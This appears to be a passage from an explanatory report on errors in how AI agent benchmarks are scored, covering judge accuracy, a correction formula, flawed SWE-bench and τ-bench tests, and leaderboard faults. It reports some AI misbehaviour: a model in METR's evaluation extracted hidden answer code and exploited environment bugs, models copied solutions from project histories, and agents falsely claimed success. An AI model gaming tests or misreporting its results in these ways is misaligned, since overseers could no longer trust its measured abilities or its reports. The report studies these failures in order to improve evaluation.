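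| Runs judged | GPT-5-mini, no tools | GPT-5-mini, tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, no tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad search | 60.8 | 65.9 | 63.7 | 72.5 |
| Deep search | 68.4 | 75.7 | 62.9 | 82.1 |
| File systems | 60.4 | 67.5 | 60.3 | 72.6 |
| Databases | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 72.7 |
| Slides | 45.1 | 76.3 | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| Text documents | 48.4 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 78.6 |
| Spreadsheets | 64.4 | 81.9 | 70.1 | 79.7 |
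| Average | 59.0 | 72.4 | 64.5 | 77.3 |

Both judges improved in every kind of task, by about 13 points on average. The largest gains were on slides, perhaps because a list of clicks and keystrokes shows little of what a finished slide looks like. Letting the judge take more steps in the environment also helped, but more reasoning did not help consistently.

In Shi and colleagues' results, Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 as a judge without tools, more than GPT-5-mini scored with them, so a stronger model can partly make up for missing evidence. These results don't quite support the paper's claim that its judges with tools consistently outperform the best judges without them.

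The F1 values are also less impressive than they look, because F1 does not count bad runs that a judge correctly rejects. On a set with equal numbers of good and bad runs, a judge that passed everything would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of about 67. The file and database runs are roughly balanced, since the researchers kept up to three successes and three failures per task, and GPT-5-mini with tools scored 67.5 and 67.3 on them. GPT-5-mini may still be more informative than a judge that passes everything, but F1 alone cannot show this. A table of false passes and false failures, like the one for *MM-ToolSandBox*, would be more useful.

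### More evidence does not always help

Claw-Eval is a counterexample. Its tasks forbid certain actions, such as emailing someone the user never authorised or closing a ticket before the problem is solved. Its scorer automatically checks the recorded calls and service logs against these rules. Ye and colleagues asked a model, Gemini 3 Flash, to find the same violations from the conversation, the tool calls and the scorer's source code.

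The model missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the full scorer had found. It also missed 15 of 118 cases in which an agent had failed to recover from an error. When the researchers added the service logs to its input, it still missed the same 12 violations and raised two false alarms. The model had the rule and the evidence but did not reliably apply the rule to the evidence, and it sometimes excused the agent's behaviour.

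Two people then reviewed the disputed cases without knowing which system had flagged them. They agreed with the full scorer on all 12 safety cases and on 13 of the 15 recovery cases. They also reviewed 50 cases that both systems had cleared and disagreed with two of the verdicts, so both systems had probably missed some problems. The model's miss rate of 12 in 27 therefore covers only violations that the rules could find, and its miss rate on other violations is unknown.

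This result and the one from Shi and colleagues are compatible. In *AJ-Bench*, the judge could look up a particular fact, such as the contents of a table. In Claw-Eval, the judge received a long record and had to compare every call with an exact rule, a job better suited to a program. The studies also used different models and tasks, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

### Checking the rubric as well as the judge

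A judge can follow its instructions perfectly and still give a wrong verdict if the instructions leave out part of the task. Ye and colleagues therefore had two people audit the rubrics of 180 Claw-Eval tasks, all of which use a model judge for at least part of the score:

| Question about the rubric | Yes |
|---|---|
| Does it measure the capability the task is meant to test? | 94.4% |
| Does it cover the main conditions for success? | 96.1% |
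| Can the scorer see the evidence it asks for? | 97.2% |

About ten of the 180 rubrics did not measure the intended capability, about seven left out an important condition and about five relied on evidence the scorer lacked. These counts may overlap. Rubrics for tasks with images and video scored lowest, at 92% to 94% on each question. Most of the problems were unclear boundaries for partial credit, which are easier to fix than a missing condition.

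In a separate test on 300 rubric items, the judges' scores exactly matched human scores on 95%. That figure applies to single items, and one run may involve several. If a run depended on five judged items and the errors were independent, all five would match the human scores only 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of the time. The real effect on passes is probably smaller, because errors tend to cluster in difficult runs and one wrong item may not change whether a run passes.

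### When to combine rules and judges

Deterministic checks take little compute and are repeatable, but they are narrow. Claw-Eval's 125 rules against forbidden actions cover 86 of its 300 tasks. Such checks miss any harmful action that their authors didn't anticipate. A model judge might detect it and can accept varied wording, but it may also give credit for a confident report of something that never happened.

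Model judges give fairly repeatable results, at least on average. When *MM-ToolSandBox* repeated the judging of the same runs, the standard deviation of success rates was below 1.3%. Judges from two other model families also ranked the agents in almost the same order. Changing the model can have a larger effect when it plays the customer as well as the judge. In Claw-Eval's dialogue tasks, replacing Claude Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.4 in both roles lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of passing all three attempts from 65.8% to 34.2%, and moved it from second place to last among three agents. Because both roles changed at once, the judge's share of this drop is unknown, but the drop shows that scores from different setups are not comparable.

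Requiring a run to satisfy both a rule and a judge reduces false passes but adds false failures. Suppose one check passes 5% of bad runs and fails 5% of good runs, while the other makes each error 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both checks will pass 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of bad runs, but at least one will fail 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 14.5% of good runs.

The gain in the first figure disappears if both checks rely on the same false evidence. A search for a success message and a judge that reads that message will both accept an effect that never happened, and so will a second judge reading the same transcript. Combining checks helps most when they use different evidence or test different parts of the task. For the order-4417 task, a program can compare the database while a judge decides whether the reply tells the customer about the refund.

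Disagreements between the two also help people choose which runs to read. If the database shows a cancellation but the judge marks the run as a failure, either the judge is wrong or the agent did something the database does not record. The labellers should also read a random sample of the runs on which the two agree, because reading only the disagreements would miss errors that both checks share.

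## What scorer errors do to reported capability

A benchmark score counts passes, but people read it as a statement about what an agent can do. Suppose an agent passes 41% of its runs on a customer-service benchmark, and a company concludes that it could handle about two-fifths of its own customers' requests. The conclusion depends on three premises:

1. A pass means that the outcome the task asked for occurred, and a failure means that it did not.
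2. The agent achieved the outcome through the ability that the benchmark claims to measure.
3. The tasks represent the wider range of work that the conclusion is about.

False passes and false failures make a score misreport whether the agent achieved the outcome. For example, WebArena's text scoring inflated scores by up to 5.2%, and a grader can also accept an effect that never occurred. Even a correct score may not show that the agent has the ability being tested. In ComtradeBench, all seven models tied with perfect records, but the scaffold had produced them. An agent that copies a published solution also achieves a real outcome without that ability.

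No scorer can establish the third premise. Even perfect scoring of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks would not show how an agent handles hotel bookings. Zhu and colleagues define two properties, outcome validity and task validity, that correspond roughly to the first two premises. For the third, they ask developers in their checklist to specify the capability a benchmark is meant to measure and justify its link to the tasks. Fixing a benchmark can also strengthen one premise while weakening another. If τ-bench's developers deleted every impossible request, the silent agent could no longer pass those tasks, but the benchmark would stop testing whether agents refuse properly.

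### The error formula

Some simple arithmetic shows how errors under the first premise change a score. It needs four quantities:

- π, the true success rate, is the share of runs in which the agent did the task.
- t is the share of these successful runs that the scorer passes.
- f is the share of failed runs that the scorer passes.
- q, the observed rate, is the share of all runs that the scorer passes, which is the published score.

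Successful runs contribute πt to the score and failed runs contribute (1 − π)f, so

q = πt + (1 − π)f.

The right-hand side equals f + π(t − f), which gives

π = (q − f) / (t − f).

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges, but it works for any scorer that returns pass or fail.

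In the earlier labelling example, t was 41% and f was 0.6%, so the score was 10% although the true success rate was 23%.

### A rare success and a good scorer

Suppose an agent succeeds in only 5% of its runs, and the scorer is right 95% of the time on successes and on failures. In 2,000 runs, this gives:

| | Scorer passes | Scorer fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent did the task | 95 | 5 | 100 |
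| Agent did not do the task | 95 | 1,805 | 1,900 |
| Total | 190 | 1,810 | 2,000 |

The reported score of 9.5% is almost double the true success rate of 5%, and half of the runs counted as passes actually failed. The scorer wrongly passes only a small share of failed runs, but there are 19 times as many failed runs as successful ones.

The same scorer would score an agent with a true success rate of 90% at 86%, and only about 0.6% of its passes would be false. Developers who have tested a scorer on easy tasks therefore can't assume its passes will be equally trustworthy on hard ones.

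The example also shows that the same scorer can overrate weak agents and underrate strong ones. The score equals the true rate π only when π = f / (f + 1 − t), which is 50% here. Lee and colleagues use a judge that passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. Its scores are too high for any model with a true rate below 75%, including a score of 30% for a model that is never right, and too low for any model with a true rate above 75%.

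### Comparing two agents

If the scorer has the same t and f for two agents, subtracting one score from the other gives

q₁ − q₂ = (π₁ − π₂)(t − f).

The errors shrink the gap between the agents but preserve their order, as long as t is greater than f. If t is 80% and f is 30%, a true gap of 10 percentage points becomes 5. Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many runs, so noisy scoring can hide a real difference even if it favours neither agent.

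The order can reverse when the error rates differ. In this example, t is 95% for both agents:

| Agent | True success rate | f | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 5% | 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 41% |
| B | 35% | 20% | 0.35 × 0.95 + 0.65 × 0.20 = 46.25% |

Agent B completes fewer tasks but leads by more than 5 points. More runs would only make people more confident in this incorrect ranking.

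Such differences are plausible because f depends on how an agent fails. In Advani's τ²-bench data, some models falsely claimed success in far more of their failed runs than others. A scorer that relied on these claims would have a much higher f for those models.

### What the correction assumes

The formula for q is exact for any one set of runs, because t and f are simply shares of those runs. The assumptions come in when someone measures t and f on a labelled sample and uses them to correct another score:

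- The human labels are right, and success is a matter of yes or no.
- The scorer has the same t and f on the new runs as on the labelled ones. This may fail if the agent, the tasks or the scorer's version changes.
- t is greater than f. If they are equal, the score contains no information about π.
- The labelled sample is large enough to estimate both rates.

The last condition is hard to meet. The human labels in *MM-ToolSandBox* imply a t of about 73% and an f of about 4% for its judge. If another agent scored 50% under this judge, the correction would give a true rate of 67%. But the estimate of t rests on only 44 successful runs, so t could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 84%, which would put the corrected rate anywhere from 85% down to 58%. Lee and colleagues calculate that, for their example judge and a score of 30%, an interval narrower than 10 percentage points would require about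 200 labelled answers, even if the judge scored an unlimited number of answers.

The correction divides by t − f, so it is unstable when t − f is small. An error of one point in q moves the estimate of π by about 1.1 points when t − f is 0.9, and by 10 points when it is 0.1.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studied the effect of measuring the error rates once and reusing them for several models. In one simulation, the true gap between two models was 5 points, and t − f was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other. Correcting both scores with the same error rates made the comparison worse than leaving them uncorrected.

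Fiedler found similar differences with real judges. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions, a judge had a t − f of 0.094 for answers by Gemma 3 and 0.382 for answers by Qwen 2.5. The 95% interval for the Gemma figure includes zero, so the judge may have been no better than chance on Gemma's answers. One comparison that used shared error rates ranked the models in the wrong order with high confidence. The judges scored answers to questions, but the same arithmetic applies to agent runs. Sharing error rates saves labelling work, but someone has to label runs from each model first to find out whether sharing is safe.

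### A 13-point gap from ungraded runs

A scorer's error rates can also differ between agents because the scorer does not grade every run. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) describes such a case. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) ran nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks with two scaffolds, Tool-Calling, which was written for this benchmark, and Generalist, which is general-purpose. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, Generalist scored 13 percentage points lower than Tool-Calling. A reader could easily conclude that general-purpose agents are much worse at this work.

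τ-bench grades a run only when the conversation formally ends, which happens if the agent transfers the customer to a human or the simulated customer sends a stop signal. Generalist often sent a closing message and exited before either happened. The benchmark then never compared the databases, and HAL stored the run as a failure. The grader had run on 98% of Tool-Calling's runs but only 51% of Generalist's.

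Liu replayed the recorded actions and graded the missing runs with the benchmark's own rule. Generalist's success rate rose from 30% to 43%, which closed the overall gap. If the new grades are right, the original process passed only about 70% of Generalist's successful runs (0.30/0.43), so t was much lower for Generalist than for Tool-Calling.

The tie may partly reflect false passes like those the silent agent gets. Most of the gain came from tasks that only read the database, where τ-bench passes any run that leaves the database unchanged. The evidence is stronger for tasks that require a change, where Generalist rose from 28% to 33% and all 23 newly passed runs contained the required change. Generalist also still trailed Tool-Calling for seven of the nine models, compared with eight before, though mostly by a few points.

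Liu found three other faults in the records of HAL and τ²-bench:

- HAL's cost figures counted some model calls twice. Reported usage was exactly double in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46, so the error changed comparisons between agents. One run listed at $149.98 had cost $74.99.
- HAL's records listed the grader's actions as the agent's in 68% of 2,334 airline runs. In 58 of them, the agent had made no tool calls, but the record showed the whole reference solution. Anyone reading these logs to check a score could be misled.
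- Rescoring old τ²-bench runs with newer software changed the results. An announced correction to the banking tasks moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. In the telecom tasks, the program misread four files and rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools, which lowered their scores by 59 to 82 points without stopping with an error.

Liu reported the three faults in HAL's system to its maintainers on September 3, 2026. The maintainers reproduced all three within five weeks and added notes to the leaderboard, but had not corrected the archived data by November 3. Liu's first audit also had a counting error, which left out 73 graded Generalist runs, and Liu later published a correction. The audit shows that such faults can change rankings, but it covers only two leaderboards and does not estimate how common the faults are.

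### SWE-bench's rankings and its tests

SWE-bench shows how much a ranking can depend on the quality of the tests. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write additional tests for SWE-bench Verified. When an agent's fix and the human reference fix behaved differently on these tests, two of the researchers checked whether the original tests were inadequate. The team also repaired the program that reads test results from the logs.

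Of the 45 entries on the December 2024 leaderboard, 11 changed rank. Zhu and colleagues' figure of 24% of the top 50 positions comes from this count. The additional tests exposed 92 wrong fixes and the repaired log reader exposed 79, with a small overlap, so the additional tests account for only about half of the errors.

The scores changed less than the changes in ranking suggest. The top ten entries lost between 0.6 and 1.4 percentage points. The leader fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, and the runner-up fell from 54.2% to the same score. When entries are this close, a few wrong verdicts can change their order.

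A newer study, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), found much larger effects. The researchers wrote tests for parts of the code that the original tests did not reach. They also had a language model write plausible but wrong fixes, then added tests to catch those that passed. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 fixes from the top 30 agents, or 19.8%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved the agent to fifth place.

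These figures depend on whether the added tests are fair. In one example, the tests reject 25 fixes that correctly handle a database password that is text but not one that is a number. A careful programmer might cover numeric passwords, but it is debatable whether an agent that did not had failed the task. *SWE-ABS* includes steps to loosen tests that are too specific to the reference fix, but any remaining excess strictness would make its estimate of false passes too high.

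OpenAI found that the original tests were already too strict in many cases. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or the instructions of 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the tests required details that the task did not mention. One test imports a function by a particular name, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.
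- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task did not ask for.
- The other 5.1% had various other flaws.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which a strong model often failed. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. Selecting tasks that the model often failed also makes false passes hard to find. The results are therefore compatible with those of *SWE-ABS*, since a benchmark can have some tests that reject good fixes and others that accept bad ones.

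The audit also found a problem with the second premise, because all the leading models it tested could reproduce some of the reference fixes or task details, so they had seen this material in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the instructions did not clearly specify. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes, so although its code was correct, the pass was partly evidence of memory.

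OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, but later withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter selected 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. Investigator agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken (27.4% of the 731), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). Some tests were too strict and others too weak. The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all 731 tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review.

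Leading models passed 80.3% of the tasks. By the engineers' count, the highest possible score would have been about 75% if every task with a fault other than weak tests had been impossible. So models must have passed some tasks that the engineers considered unfair. They may have guessed, remembered or found the missing details. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

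### One model, three estimates

The largest uncertainty in a score can come from the rule for which passes count. METR (2026) encountered this when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

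| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

This happened because the model exploited bugs in the environment or used methods that the tasks prohibited, not because of keyword matching. Such behavior violates the second premise, but the case still shows how much scoring can change a capability estimate, since the highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest.

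Each way of handling these runs has a weakness. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Counting them as failures assumes the model could not have solved the tasks honestly, which nobody observed. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond other leading models and would not enable fully automated AI research. Publishing all three estimates showed that the time horizon alone could not support that judgement.

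### Which error costs more

If a company lets an agent act without supervision, false passes will usually do more harm than false failures, because each may be a customer's order that the agent did not cancel. False failures may do more harm if employees check every result, since they may lead the company to reject a cheaper agent that would have been good enough. In either case, the company is choosing between products, so it should worry most about errors that favour one of them.

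People who measure progress over time need stable error rates more than low ones. A scorer that always passes 5% of failed runs shifts results predictably, but a change in that rate can look like a change in ability. Errors also limit the range of possible scores. An agent that never succeeds still scores 5% with this scorer, and if the scorer passes only 85% of successful runs, scores will level off near 85% even if agents keep improving. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which led OpenAI to ask whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark.

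In tests for dangerous abilities, false failures are usually the more serious error because they can make a dangerous model look safe, while false passes may lead to unnecessary restrictions. CVE-Bench's faulty database check inflated success rates by up to 33 points, so it erred on the side of caution. But when a pass means that a safeguard worked, false passes are the errors that hide danger.

The total harm from scorer errors depends on how many there are and how harmful each one is. In the example with a true success rate of 5%, the scorer produced 95 false passes and five false failures, so each false failure would have to be 19 times as harmful as a false pass for the two kinds of error to do equal total harm. That is easy to imagine when testing whether a model can help build a weapon, but not when choosing between booking assistants.

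A score of zero is particularly easy to misread in safety testing. If a scorer passes none of 300 independent runs, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its pass rate at about 1%. But if the scorer recognises only 20% of real successes, the true success rate could be as high as 5%, and if nobody has measured the share it recognises, the score sets no useful limit. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studied model judges that look for faults in deployed transaction agents, reaches the same conclusion about a judge that reports no faults. Only independent human labels can show whether the faults are absent or the judge is missing them.

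### What a score report should disclose

A reader needs enough information to check the premises and estimate the errors. Much of it takes little work to provide:

- The model, the scaffold, and which decisions each of them made.
- The versions of the scorer and the tasks. If the developers rescore old runs, Liu recommends publishing the results before and after.
- The share of runs that the scorer graded, with crashed and ungraded runs listed separately from failures.
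- What the scorer read, such as the agent's text, its calls or the final state, and who produced each action in the published logs.
- Estimates of t and f from human labels, with the sample sizes and intervals. For comparisons, Fiedler recommends reporting t − f separately for each model.
- The score of an agent that does nothing, and the statistical uncertainty in all the scores. Zhu and colleagues also ask for evidence of how much any known flaws affect the results.
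- The score under each reasonable treatment of disputed runs, as METR did for cheating.
- Known faults, recorded in the downloadable data as well as on the website, because people who have copied the data may never see a web notice.
- Any right of the model's developer to approve the report. METR disclosed that OpenAI had such a right.

Liu's checks for ungraded runs and double-counted costs need only a few lines of code. Human labels take more work, but even a modest sample can change the estimated success rate. Suppose an agent passes 410 of 1,000 runs, fails 570, and leaves 20 ungraded. Two people label 60 random passes and 60 random failures, and find three false passes and six false failures. The estimated number of successes among the graded runs is 410 × 0.95 + 570 × 0.10 ≈ 447. Depending on how many of the ungraded runs succeeded, the true success rate is about 45% to 47%, before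 allowing for sampling error. The report could give that range, with its uncertainty, next to the score of 41%.
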